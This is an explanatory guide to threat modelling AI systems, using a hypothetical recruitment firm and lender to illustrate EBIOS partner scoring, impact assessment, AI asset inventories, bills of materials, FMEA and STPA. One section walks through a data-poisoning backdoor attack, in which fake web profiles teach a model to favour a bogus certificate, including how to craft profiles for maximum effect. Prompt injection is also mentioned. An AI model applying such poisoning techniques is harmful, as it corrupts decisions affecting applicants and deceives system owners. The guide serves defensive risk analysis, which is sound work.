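The firm could give each applicant the main reasons in words, such as "little experience of managing staff", without any figures. It could also limit explanations to one per application and let an independent auditor examine the whole model in confidence. The applicant could then dispute the stated reasons, though she would have to rely on the auditor to check whether they were the real ones. The supplier would still face some risk from a competitor who sent in hundreds of invented CVs.

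The supplier also has its own reasons to want explanations. *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), which France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, published with partner agencies from 18 other countries, lists the theft of model parameters as one of the main kinds of attack on AI. But it also treats opacity as a security problem, because opacity makes the causes of errors harder to find and incidents harder to investigate. So the two sides disagree mainly about what outsiders should see. The stakeholder map can't resolve that disagreement, so someone with the authority to decide has to, and should record whose interest they put second and why.

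### Rating partners with EBIOS Risk Manager

A map can easily run to dozens of suppliers and contractors, and a team can't investigate all of them equally. ANSSI has a method for ranking them, called EBIOS Risk Manager. It consists of five workshops, and in the third the team estimates how useful each partner would be to an attacker who wanted to reach the organisation. ANSSI's *EBIOS Risk Manager* (2019) gives the formula:

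threat level = (dependency × penetration) / (cyber maturity × trust)

Each factor gets a score from 1 to 4. The scales, in slightly shortened form, are as follows.

| Score | Dependency | Penetration | Cyber maturity | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strategic functions don't need the partner | No access, or ordinary user access to staff devices | Occasional, unwritten rules | Nobody can assess the partner's intentions |
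| 2 | Useful to strategic functions | Administrator access to staff devices, or physical access to the sites | Rules exist without an overall policy | Neutral intentions |
| 3 | Essential but not exclusive | Administrator access to business servers, such as databases | An overall policy, still largely reactive | Known and probably positive intentions |
| 4 | Essential, with no substitute in the short term | Administrator access to core infrastructure, or physical access to server rooms | Proactive risk management | Fully known and compatible intentions |

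The result ranges from 1/16 (about 0.06) to 16. Dependency and penetration raise it because they make the partner a more valuable entry point, while maturity and trust lower it.

The penetration scale needs an addition to suit AI. It measures access to computers, but a supplier who only sends a model, or a contractor who only sends a file of labels, may have no such access. ANSSI invites users to adapt the scales, so the recruitment firm could give a penetration score of at least 3 to anyone who supplies a model or training data that shapes its decisions.

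The firm can't operate without its model supplier and couldn't replace it quickly (4). The supplier shapes every decision (3), has a sound security policy (3) and is probably well disposed (3):

(4 × 3) / (3 × 3) ≈ 1.3.

The labelling contractor is useful but not essential (2). It too shapes the model's decisions (3), but it has only informal security rules (1), and the firm has no reason to think it either friendly or hostile (2):

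(2 × 3) / (1 × 2) = 3.

The firm then compares these results with its own thresholds. ANSSI's *Guide EBIOS RM* (2024) gives the example of a vaccine maker with thresholds of 0.2, 0.9 and 2.5. With those thresholds, the contractor is in the danger zone (above 2.5), where the firm should either reduce the threat or end the relationship. The supplier is in the control zone (0.9 to 2.5), where the firm can tolerate the threat but should monitor it closely. The team normally includes partners in either zone in the attack scenarios it writes next. It can leave out partners in the watch zone (0.2 to 0.9).

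Without the addition to the scale, both partners might score 1 for penetration. The contractor's result would fall to 1 and the supplier's to about 0.44, which would put the supplier in the watch zone. The team could then leave the supplier out of the scenarios, even though a tampered model from it could affect every applicant.

The zones also determine how far down the supply chain to look. ANSSI suggests examining the partners of a partner in the control zone, and going one level further for a partner in the danger zone. This is useful for labelling, since a contractor may subcontract the work to a firm that subcontracts it again. ANSSI's 2025 paper adds that AI supply chains depend on computing capacity, models and software libraries, and data, and that the firms involved vary considerably in cyber maturity. The paper has no scoring system, but some of its questions would help a team choose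 scores, such as whether vendors meet cybersecurity standards (maturity), what reputation they have (trust), and whether the contract has a reversibility clause, which would let the customer take its data elsewhere (dependency).

The formula also helps a team compare remedies. If the firm got the contractor to adopt proper security rules, raising its maturity from 1 to 2, the score would halve to 1.5. Having the firm's own staff recheck the labels before training might instead justify lowering penetration from 3 to 2, which would give a score of 2. The first remedy lowers the score more, but it depends on the contractor's cooperation. In the vaccine example, an IT provider scores 3, and a security audit and action plan would raise its maturity from 2 to 3 and lower its score to 2. The provider resists because the measures would change how it works, and management considers buying a stake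 in it or replacing it. ANSSI therefore warns against counting a measure before it is in place.

The scores look more precise than they are. A penetration score of 4 doesn't mean twice as much access as a score of 2, so the firm can use the results to decide to look at the contractor first, but not to judge how much more dangerous it is. Small disagreements can also change the results. If an analyst gave the contractor 2 for maturity, it would move out of the danger zone even though nothing about it had changed. ANSSI asks teams to record their reasons for each score and leaves the final decision to the people in charge. For example, the project manager at the vaccine maker chooses not to treat its chemical suppliers as critical. They score 1.3, the same as the model supplier here.

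### What the rating leaves out

The formula also applies to a rejected applicant. The firm doesn't depend on any one applicant (1), she has no access to its computers (1), her own security is probably informal (1) and her intentions are neutral (2). Her score is 0.5, which is in the watch zone. It would be the same whether or not the firm treated her fairly, because the formula measures how an attacker could use her to harm the firm.

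The vaccine maker's list of outside stakeholders contains hospitals, pharmacies, wholesalers, universities, regulators, laboratories and suppliers, but not the people who receive the vaccines. The list omits them because ANSSI's EBIOS Risk Manager uses "stakeholders" to mean those who interact with the system in its normal operation, a narrower group than everyone the system affects.

Harm to the public can still enter the analysis through the severity of an incident. In the example, the vaccine maker gives sabotage of its production the highest severity, partly because it could happen at the peak of an epidemic. But each incident has to start with damage to something the organisation needs for its mission, and the method covers only deliberate digital attacks, so it would not cover a model that rejects women because past recruiters did.

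The gap matters for budgets as well as lists. ENISA warns that organisations that treat security purely as an economic risk may decide that incidents are unlikely and keep putting off the expense. That decision is even easier when someone else bears the losses.

### Impact assessment

An impact assessment instead examines what the system could do to people. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives organisations voluntary guidance on carrying one out. It covers how the system's intended and foreseeable uses could affect individuals, groups and society. URM Consulting count AI subjects as stakeholders in such an assessment, so the rejected applicant belongs in it even though she scores only 0.5 under EBIOS.

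Article 27 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, will make an assessment of this kind compulsory for some organisations. Before first using a high-risk system, they will have to describe how they intend to use it, for how long and how often. They will also have to identify which groups of people it is likely to affect and what specific harm it could do to them. The assessment must explain how humans will oversee the system and what will happen if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The organisations must then notify a public authority of the results.

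The Article 27 duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and users of systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set the price of their life or health insurance. The Act classes CV screening as high-risk, but the duty would generally not apply to a private recruitment firm working for private employers. It would apply to a city council that used the same model to hire its staff. The applicants could lose just as much in either case, so the firm has good reason to do the assessment anyway.

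Neither method replaces the other. Article 27 would lead the council to name applicants as an affected group and to consider bias, but it doesn't require a rating of the labelling contractor, whose poor security could let an attacker introduce that bias. A team can use the same stakeholder map for both, starting EBIOS from the access column and the impact assessment from the column of possible losses.

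### Asking the people affected

An organisation can complete an impact assessment without speaking to any outsiders. The preamble to the AI Act suggests involving representatives of affected groups, but Article 27 itself doesn't require it. Research on participation suggests that guessing what these groups would say is a poor substitute for asking them.

*Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues, 2019) describes workshops on the use of algorithms in child welfare, with 83 participants who included families who had dealt with child welfare agencies, agency staff and service providers. Much of the participants' discomfort with the algorithms came from a general distrust of the existing system. A team of engineers would probably have looked for errors in the model, but a more accurate model would not have removed that distrust.

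Participation can also change the system itself. For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked with a charity that distributes donated food to organisations in need. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built a simple model of how the charity should choose recipients, and the models then voted on each donation. The resulting algorithm distributed food better by the study's measures, and participants considered the process fairer. The exercise also exposed inconsistencies in how staff had been making these decisions, a kind of weakness that vulnerability identification should find.

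The food charity was a favourable setting because its stakeholders shared a broad goal and nobody had an obvious reason to cheat. Applicants competing for one job have a reason to cheat, and a recruitment firm that let them shape the scoring would have to allow for that. Neither study tested whether a team finds more threats and vulnerabilities when affected people take part.

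## What are the assets of an AI system?

Once a team knows who its stakeholders are and what they value, it needs a list of assets, the things that an attacker or an accident could damage, expose or take away. Two published inventories can help. ENISA's has about 70 entries in six categories. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid of Intel, 2025) lists only eight types of asset and is meant for teams that build products around AI components made by other companies.

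### ENISA's six categories

The recruitment firm has assets in every category:

- *Data* includes raw, labelled, training, validation and test data. The firm has old applications and the contractor's labels.
- *Models* covers algorithms and settings as well as the trained model and its performance.
- *Actors* are people and organisations, such as data scientists, cloud providers and the model's supplier.
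- *Processes* include collecting, labelling and storing data, and maintaining the model after launch.
- *Environment and tools* covers cloud servers, networks, processors and software libraries.
- *Artefacts* is a mixed category of documents and by-products, such as test cases, requirements, data governance policies and access control lists, which record who may read or change which files.

ENISA also assigns each asset to one or more of twelve stages in a system's life, from choosing a business goal to checking whether the system achieved it.

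Artefacts such as access control lists are easy to overlook. ENISA describes how these lists can fail when one group of users contains another. If an administrator at the firm adds the labelling contractor's group to a larger group that can edit the training data, everyone at the contractor can edit the data too, possibly without anyone noticing. A team that had listed only the data and the model as assets might never check who can edit them.

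### Intel's eight types

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues classify AI assets by their role in the computation. The examples below apply this classification to the recruitment firm.

- *Inputs* are everything the model receives with a request, including the CV, the firm's instructions and any text that other software adds. An attacker who can add to the input can attempt prompt injection, and one who can read it gets applicants' personal details.
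- *Outputs* are what the model returns, such as a score or a request to use a tool. A dishonest applicant wants a higher score. A competitor wants thousands of scores in order to copy the model. Error messages also count as outputs and can leak information about the system.
- *Output details or explanations* include the model's confidence and the facts that affected its decision most. They are separate from outputs because some attacks depend on them. An applicant who sees only "reject" can't tell whether editing his CV has helped. If he can see the model's estimate of his suitability rise from 41% to 44%, he knows to continue in the same direction.
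- *Datasets* include the examples used for training and validation, their labels, and any documents that the system retrieves while running. An attacker may want to steal the personal data in them or change what the model learns.
- *Model parameters* are the learned numbers, along with the temporary values that the model computes as it runs and the updates it receives in training. A thief gets the model without paying to train it, and can practise attacks on his copy where nobody will see them.
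- *Validation or monitoring criteria* are the rules for deciding whether the data or the model is good enough. The firm might investigate whenever its shortlisting rates for men and women differ by more than five percentage points. An attacker who knows this can keep his interference below the limit, and one who can edit the rule can raise the limit.
- *Validation or monitoring results* are what those checks found. A report that the model overrates CVs with many certificates tells an attacker where it fails and saves him the trial and error. If he can falsify the report, the developers may leave the fault in place.
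- *Hyperparameters* are settings that developers choose before or during training, such as the number of layers in the model, the size of each adjustment to its parameters, and the rules for selecting data. Good ones are expensive to find, so competitors want them. A saboteur could change the minimum length for a CV in the training data and so remove most school leavers from it.

### Where the lists differ

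The main gap in ENISA's asset list is live traffic. The list has ten entries for data, but none for the CV an applicant has just sent or the score the model returns. ENISA knew that attackers could use inputs, because its list of threats includes adversarial examples, but it recorded the affected assets as the model and the data. A team using the asset list today would have no obvious place to record prompt injection. The list also has no entry for explanations, and the closest it has to validation results is "model performance".

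Intel's eight asset types leave out people, software libraries, hardware and policies, so a team that used them alone would list the labels but not the contractor who writes them. This is partly deliberate, because Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues expect teams to add the eight types to an existing security analysis that already covers ordinary software and hardware. Their worked example of a coding assistant includes login credentials and command-line access, which are not among the eight.

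Neither inventory lists an applicant's fair hearing. ENISA's comes closest with "value proposition", which includes the benefits that stakeholders expect from a product, but the firm would have to use its stakeholder map to identify the fair hearing itself.

It makes sense to use both lists. ENISA's long list is a good checklist for a team worried about missing an asset. The short list of eight asset types is better for comparing systems, because an attack described in terms of those types can apply to any product that has them.

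### Control over a part

Most assets have components, and an attacker often controls only one of them. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues distinguish nine capabilities that an attacker can have over an asset, two of which matter most here. An attacker can *contribute* to an asset if he can add material to it but cannot read the rest. He can *influence* it if he can affect it through another asset.

A capability over a component generally gives an attacker a weaker capability over the whole. Suppose a dataset combines records from a source the attacker controls with records from a trusted source. The attacker can alter their own records, as long as the changes are subtle enough to pass inspection, but can't see the trusted ones. Their capability over the whole dataset is therefore limited to contributing records.

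Applying the rule involves some judgement. The paper treats full control over some of the raw data as the ability to make limited changes to the dataset, but full control over a tool's description as only the ability to contribute to the prompt that contains it. Weaker abilities can still be harmful. Prompt injection requires only the ability to contribute to the input, and some data poisoning only the ability to contribute to the training data.

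Assets also depend on one another. The model depends on the training data, the output depends on the model and the input, and the choice of hyperparameters depends on the validation results. An attacker who can change an asset can therefore influence whatever depends on it. An attacker can also learn about an asset by observing what depends on it, for example by studying a model's behaviour to learn about its training data.

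### From a web page to a wrong score

Suppose the recruitment firm adds career profiles from the public web to its past applications, giving it 20,000 training examples. The owner of a bogus college wants employers to value the college's certificate.

1. He publishes 60 profiles of invented people who hold the certificate. He controls these pages completely, though the profiles have to look credible.
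2. The firm's software copies the pages into its raw data.
3. The labelling contractor finds the profiles impressive and marks all 60 "interview". The college owner has now contributed 0.3% of the dataset without seeing any of the rest.
4. The firm retrains its model, which learns to favour the certificate. He has influenced the parameters.
5. He sells the certificate, and the buyers list it on their CVs.
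6. The model scores the buyers too highly, and a better applicant loses her interview.

It may seem odd that 0.3% of the data could be enough. A simple model called logistic regression turns a weighted total of the facts in a CV into a probability p that the applicant should get an interview. Each round of training then changes the certificate's weight in proportion to

Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 if the label on example i is "interview" and 0 if it is "reject", and xᵢ is 1 if the example mentions the certificate and 0 if it doesn't. The 19,940 genuine examples never mention it, so their terms are all zero. In the fake examples, y is 1 and p is less than 1, so all 60 push the weight up and nothing pushes it down.

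The push is small when p is already close to 1. The college owner therefore does best with profiles that impress the contractor but don't score highly with the model, perhaps because they tell a good story in words that have little weight in the model. Larger models are more complicated, but they can also learn from a rare phrase that always appears with the same label.

This is a backdoor attack, with the certificate as the hidden trigger. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that such an attacker must be able both to contribute to the training data and to put the trigger into an input. The second is easy at the recruitment firm, because applicants write their own CVs. Checking whether the college existed might expose the attack, but rechecking the labels probably would not, since the contractor labelled the profiles sensibly.

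### The same asset at different stages

The college owner needed access to the data only while the firm was collecting it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues compare the access an attacker could typically gain at three stages.

| Asset | Data collection | Training | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Full access | Read only | Not present |
| Model parameters | Not present | Write access required | Read only |
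| Inputs | Write access during collection | Read in batches | Users write them |
| Outputs | Not present | Performance measures only | Full outputs |

The dataset is most exposed during collection because nearly every step of collection is meant to change it. If the data comes from a camera, for example, an attacker can alter the scene in front of the lens, disable the camera, tamper with images in its local storage or intercept them on the way to the server. Later steps use the altered images.

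Training software only needs to read the dataset, so a careful team can prevent it from changing the stored copy. However, developers often vary the examples as they feed them to the model, such as by replacing words with synonyms. An attacker who compromises the library that does this can feed the model any examples without touching the stored data. The changes don't need to be subtle, because saving and reviewing every varied example is usually impractical.

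The training data is "not present" in deployment, but other datasets may be. If the system retrieves documents, the collection it searches is a dataset that must be available while the system runs. Many companies also save live inputs for retraining. If the recruitment firm does this, anyone who can submit a CV can contribute to its next training set.

### Assets made by somebody else

A firm that buys a model can inspect its own labels but not how the model was trained. ENISA notes that many organisations customise the same few highly tuned models, which it calls "Teachers", so a fault in one could affect many systems.

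If the firm assumes that an attacker had full control of any bought model before it arrived, every bought model will look equally dangerous. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues let a team assume that the attacker had less control if it can justify this from the model's provenance (the record of where it came from and how its producer made it), the producer's reputation, or facts about the model itself, such as wide use and public research. The team states each assumption as a capability that an attacker may or may not have had, as it does for its own system, so that it can analyse the model and the system together.

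The recruitment firm's record might look like this. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

| Assumption | Justification | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changed the model file on its way to the firm | Its hash matches the one that the supplier published | The file may have been unsound from the start |
| Outsiders could contribute to the training data but not rewrite it | The supplier says that it collected public web pages and stored them securely | The firm can't check this |
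| Nobody at the supplier planted a backdoor | The supplier is an established company with a lot to lose | One dishonest employee may be enough |
| The model has no obvious serious fault | Many companies use it, and researchers have studied it | They may have studied an older version or a different use |

A supplier's good reputation may justify trust in its computers and staff, but it gives little reason to trust the web pages that the supplier collected from strangers. Popularity is even weaker evidence. If each company trusts a model because other companies use it, the number of users can grow without anybody testing the model. Research is better evidence, but a backdoor can remain hidden from anyone who doesn't know the trigger.

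The firm can reuse these assumptions if it builds another product on the same model, since they concern how the supplier made the model. It would still have to work out the consequences for the new product, because an altered model that misjudges applicants in one product might reveal their data in another. The firm should also date each justification and check that it is still valid.

### Bills of materials for AI

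Provenance would be more useful if suppliers recorded it in a standard form. Manufacturers have long used a bill of materials, a structured list of a product's parts. According to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), software developers adopted the idea to track where their components came from, but the standard formats did not fully cover datasets and models.

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published guidelines on what a bill of materials for AI should contain. They cover seven groups of information: the document itself, the whole system, its models, its datasets, its infrastructure, its security measures and its performance. The information on a model includes its producer, version, hash and any earlier model it was derived from. For a dataset, it includes the origin, the labelling method and whether the data is sensitive. These elements supplement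 the usual list for software, which the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, updated in July in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

The recruitment firm could send the list to its supplier as a set of questions. Under the guidelines, authors should write "unknown" for the version or hash if they lack the information, which is more useful than a blank. But the guidelines are voluntary, and the working group warns that a bill of materials isn't enough by itself and needs to feed into tools such as vulnerability scanners. The group also considered including a system's degree of autonomy, which would help a team estimate the damage from a compromise, but decided against making it a separate element.

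In practice, bills of materials for AI models are often incomplete. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic tool to produce bills of materials for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The bills listed a licence for 73% of the models, datasets for 39% and hyperparameters for 25%. Only 211 models had a meaningful description.

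The average completeness score of 54 out of 100 overstates how much the bills of materials documented, because every bill received 20 points for required fields such as a serial number. The average was under 20% for the documentation most relevant to a risk assessment, such as datasets and limitations. Some of the gaps may come from the tool, which gave nearly every model the same score for one category of information, but a team that relied on such bills would still have little evidence for its assumptions.

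Even a complete bill may be wrong. *AIBoMGen* (2026) reports that most mainstream training platforms prioritize ease of use over letting anyone verify how a developer trained a model. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen as a tool that records the datasets and software during training and signs the result. But if the recruitment firm had used such a tool, the dataset with 60 fake profiles would still have appeared in a complete and correctly signed bill.

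Most of these documents cover components but not people. The format in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) also records the roles of developers, subject experts and ethics boards, which brings it closer to ENISA's "actors".

### What an asset is worth, and to whom

A bill of materials lists what a system contains but not how much each part matters. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues distinguish assets that are valuable in themselves from those that protect or lead to other assets. An encryption key, for example, is worth protecting because of the data it unlocks. Validation results can also belong to the second kind, since an attacker may want them only to plan an attack on something else. A team should therefore value assets of this second kind by what an attacker could reach with them.

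An asset's value also depends on the stakeholder. The team can ask what each stakeholder would lose if someone read the asset, altered it or withheld it. The recruitment firm's answers for three assets might be as follows.

| Asset | Applicants, past and present | The firm | Model supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past applications | Privacy, if someone reads them | Accurate scores, if someone alters them | Little |
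| Parameters of the bought model | A fair score, if someone alters them | Its service, if the supplier withdraws them | Its main product, if someone copies them |
| Validation results | Evidence of unfair treatment, if the firm withholds them | Protection from attacks and legal claims, if someone leaks them | Its reputation, if someone publishes them |

In the row for validation results, applicants are harmed if they can't read the results. This would look wrong in many security inventories, where the usual worry is that an outsider will read a confidential document. A single rating of "confidential, high value" would hide this difference, so the inventory should record what would happen to the asset and who would be harmed.

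Averaging the ratings causes a similar problem. Suppose the firm rates possible losses from 0 to 3. For past applications, it gives 3 for applicants, 2 for itself and 0 for the supplier, an average of about 1.7. For the model's parameters, the ratings in the same order are 1, 2 and 3, an average of 2. The parameters then rank higher, even though a leak of past applications could seriously harm thousands of people. The firm would do better to use the highest rating in each row and note which party it applies to. Both assets then score 3, and the firm can separate them by asking how many people would suffer the loss and whether anyone could undo it.

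## How do high-level concerns become specific problems to look for?

When a team asks stakeholders what they could lose, many will say they want the system to be safe, fair or accountable. The team can't assess these high-level concerns until someone names an event that would count as a failure.

Formal definitions of high-level concerns help only partly. ISO/IEC define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", so somebody still has to decide which risks are tolerable, and to whom. They define accountability as the property that lets people trace an entity's actions uniquely to that entity. A lender could meet that definition by tracing every refusal to a particular version of its software and still leave a refused applicant with nobody to complain to.

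*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports the same difficulty in industry, based on interviews with 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Participants started from their employers' published AI principles, but these were too abstract to show them which stakeholders to put first. One product manager said that sociologists tend to think about harm and engineers about failure, so colleagues can use the same word but look for different problems.

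### From a concern to a test

A team can make a concern specific by naming an event that a stakeholder would count as a loss, then the condition under which it would happen, then an observation or test that would reveal the condition. The table gives two examples for a hypothetical lender that uses a model to rank loan applications and funds them from the top of the list until the money runs out.

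| Step | Accountability | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | Somebody should answer for these decisions | The ranking should treat both sides of the city alike |
| Loss | The lender refuses an applicant because of an error, and she can't get anyone to correct it | The lender refuses people in the south who would have repaid more often than similar people in the north |
| Condition | The lender doesn't keep the data behind each score, or the staff who handle complaints can't change a decision | The model underrates southern applicants because the lender has made few loans there and has little to learn from |
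| Test | Recompute old scores, and complain about a planted error | Among people who would repay, compare the share funded in each area |

For accountability, the team could pick 50 refusals at random and ask an employee who had no part in them to recompute each score from the stored records. Fifty successes would be encouraging but not conclusive, because if 6% of all records were faulty, a sample of 50 would still contain none of them about one time in twenty (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). The team should also submit a dummy application with an income of £2,400 instead of £24,000, complain about the refusal, and time how long the correction takes. This would detect a problem that the first test would miss, where the records are perfect but the complaints staff have no power to act on them.

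The result of a fairness test depends on which loss the team wrote down. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each area, and 800 in the north and 600 in the south would repay, perhaps because jobs in the south are less secure. The lender funds 80% of those who would repay and 10% of those who wouldn't, in both areas. The test in the table shows no difference. But the lender has funded 660 people in the north and only 520 in the south, and a resident worried that too little money reaches the south would call that a failure. A team that had written only "fairness" might have used whichever measure its software offered.

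The fairness test also requires knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid, which the lender doesn't know. To find out, the lender could fund a small random sample of low-ranked applications or buy records of how refused applicants repaid other lenders. If it can do neither, the team should record the problem as untested rather than absent.

### ENISA's mapping from security properties

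ENISA starts with confidentiality (only authorized people can read something), integrity (it is accurate and complete) and availability (it is there when people need it), then states which wider properties a failure in one of these may weaken.

| Wider property | Confidentiality fails | Integrity fails | Availability fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | | Yes | Yes |
| Safety | | Yes | Yes |
| Transparency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
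| Explainability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accountability | | Yes | |
| Personal data protection | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A security team can use the table to find a starting point. If the lender's customers worry about accountability, the team can look for ways somebody might alter the record of decisions.

The empty cells are less reliable. ENISA don't link confidentiality to safety, yet a leaked loan file could give a violent man his former partner's new address. The mapping also covers only some of the ways a wider property can fail, so a team that worked only from the table would miss others. For example, the lender's complaints staff may lack the power to correct an error even though every file is secret, accurate and available, and a model can be impossible to explain even when nobody has breached anything.

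### Does bias breach integrity?

ENISA gives "biased" input data as an example of a breach of integrity, and says this can lead a system to misclassify people and exclude them from services. ISO/IEC's definition of integrity refers to protecting the accuracy and completeness of assets and doesn't mention tampering, so a dataset can fail it even if nobody has tampered with the data.

Whether ENISA's label fits depends on the kind of bias. The lender's data would be incomplete if a software fault dropped half of the southern applicants, and inaccurate if one branch had recorded every late payment as a default. The label fits both cases, and neither involves an attacker.

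The harder case is a dataset that correctly records every loan the lender made during a period when its managers refused most southern applicants. It is complete as a history of the lender's loans but incomplete as evidence of who would repay, so it breaches integrity only if the team has said the data must show who would repay. Data that is accurate and complete for both purposes could still lead to a ranking that many people consider unfair, if past discrimination has left southern applicants with lower incomes and they default more often as a result. Calling this a breach of integrity would make the term too broad.

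The label also affects which checks people run. Security staff usually check integrity with hashes, signatures and access lists, and the accurate but one-sided dataset would pass all of these. If the team files bias under integrity alone, someone may mark it as dealt with after confirming that the file hasn't changed. It is safer to record bias as a separate challenge.

### Seven kinds of failure without an attacker

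*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) analyses three systems: a model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, software that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and text-to-image models. These systems provide examples for most of TR 24028's seven headings on failures that involve no attacker. The examples are failures that analysts foresaw, not reports of accidents.

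- *Bias.* Developers of text-to-image models often filter non-English text out of the training data. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, point out that the filter may also remove new English words and words that particular social groups use. Artists from those groups may then find that the model can't draw what they describe.
- *Unpredictability.* Developers retrain a model, or people find new uses for it, and its abilities outgrow its safeguards. An image model might learn to draw convincing documents while its filter still checks only for nudity.
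- *Opaqueness.* The sepsis alarm goes off, the doctor can't tell why, and she orders the wrong laboratory test.
- *Faults of specification.* The people who build an image model's safety filters receive incomplete requirements, so they leave out a kind of content that somebody else assumed they would block.
- *Faults of implementation.* The team that prepares the sepsis data selects the wrong clinical measurements for the model to learn from.
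- *Faults of use.* Software misses a tumour in a scan, and doctors decide on treatment without asking an experienced specialist to look at the images. This example comes from *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022).
- *Hardware faults.* The insulin pump releases less than the software ordered.

One incident can fall under several headings. With better training, the doctor might have coped with the opaque alarm, so her mistake is partly a fault of use. The headings are more useful for thinking of problems to look for than for classifying incidents.

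ENISA's eight threat categories include other events that involve no attacker, such as outages, natural disasters and legal action. The lender, for instance, might lose the use of its model overnight if a court stopped it from using postcodes. None of the eight is specifically for bias or opaqueness, so a team has reason to consult both lists.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Safety engineers have more systematic ways to search a system for problems than working through a list of headings. One of the oldest is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which dates from a US military procedure of 1949, according to *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022). Mauri and Damiani combined FMEA with STRIDE.

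A small part of the lender's system will serve as an example. Applicants upload a photo of a payslip, software reads the monthly income from it, a loan officer can correct the figure, and the model uses the figure in its ranking. In an FMEA, the analyst takes these steps:

1. List what each part has to do. Here, the software has to read the monthly income.
2. List the failure modes, meaning the ways in which each task could go wrong. It helps to ask whether the part could do nothing, too little, too much or something unintended.
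3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity (S) from 1 to 10.
4. Find the cause and score how often it is likely to occur (O) from 1 to 10.
5. Identify the existing controls and score detection (D) from 1 to 10, where 10 means that people are least likely to notice the failure.
6. Multiply the scores to get a risk priority number, S × O × D.
7. Recommend remedies, starting with the highest numbers.

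| Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Existing control | S | O | D | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads no figure | The application waits for a clerk | Blurred photo | Software reports a blank | 2 | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| Reads weekly pay as monthly | The lender refuses someone who would have repaid | Few weekly payslips in the test data | The officer may notice | 7 | 4 | 8 | 224 |
| Reads a figure that is too high | Someone borrows more than she can repay | Unusual layout | The officer checks a bank statement | 8 | 2 | 3 | 48 |

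The weekly payslip failure has the highest priority because people are unlikely to catch it, even though it is neither the most frequent failure nor the most severe. If the software had to find the pay period on every payslip and report any payslip where it couldn't, D might fall to 2 and the priority to 56.

*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* notes that the scores are subjective where data is missing, and questions whether multiplying them makes sense. With detection at 5, a catastrophic but very rare failure (10 × 1 × 5) gets the same priority as a trivial but constant one (1 × 10 × 5). A team should therefore look at any failure with a high severity score, whatever its total.

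### System-theoretic process analysis

FMEA treats an accident as the result of some part failing. In systems with a lot of software, every part can work as its designers intended and the combination can still do harm. Nancy Leveson proposed a different model of accidents in the early 2000s, and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) grew out of it. In STPA, the analyst studies who or what controls each part of the system, and what information they get back. For the payslips, the analysis has four steps:

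1. *Define the losses, the hazards and the boundary.* The loss is that the lender refuses someone who would have repaid. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss, in this case that the model ranks an application on a wrong income figure. The boundary takes in the software and the lender's staff, but not the employer who prints the payslip, because the lender has no control over him.
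2. *Draw the control structure.* The head of lending sets officers a target of 40 files an hour. An officer can correct the income figure, and sees the payslip and any warnings from the software. The head of lending sees how many files the officers clear and how many borrowers default.
3. *Find the unsafe control actions.* The analyst asks when it would be dangerous to leave out an action, to take it, to take it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. An officer might leave a weekly figure uncorrected, "correct" a figure that was right, make the correction after the money has run out, or stop reading before she reaches the payslip from a second job.
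4. *Explain how each could happen.* A careful officer might leave the weekly figure alone because she believes that the software warns her about every doubtful reading, when it only warns her about blurred photos. Her target also gives her just 90 seconds a file. And the head of lending never learns of the mistake, because people whom the lender refused can't default.

The analyst then writes requirements to prevent these scenarios. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a simple way to start: invert each hazard into a constraint. Here, the constraint is that the model must not rank an application on a wrong income figure. One resulting requirement is that an officer must confirm the pay period first, and the team can test this by counting the applications that the model ranked without confirmation. STPA produces much the same chain from loss to test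 as before, but with a more thorough search for the conditions in between.

In the FMEA, the officer was a control with a score of 8. The STPA shows that she is a poor control, partly because of her manager's target. However, STPA doesn't estimate likelihoods, so it doesn't give the team a ranking. *Beyond the ML Model* suggests that people who know one process in detail are well placed to do an FMEA, while STPA needs someone with a view of the whole system. It also recommends starting STPA earlier, since interactions between parts and people are often harder to change than any single part.

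### Trials on machine-learning systems

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani and colleagues applied both methods to a text-to-image product at three stages: the preparation of training data, the combination of the model with filters, and a filmmaker's use of the product to plan a video. They gathered information from workshops with 15 artists and interviews with 8 people who developed or evaluated such models. The lead author then spent 10 to 12 hours on each method at each stage, or 60 to 72 hours in all.

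| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining models | 14 | 16 |
| Use by a filmmaker | 11 | 9 |

Both methods revealed the English-word filter problem, but only STPA revealed failures between teams, such as the responsible AI team sending its filtering requirements too late for the product team to act on them. Neither method was designed for social and ethical harms, but 12 of the 22 failure modes in the data stage had clear social or ethical implications.

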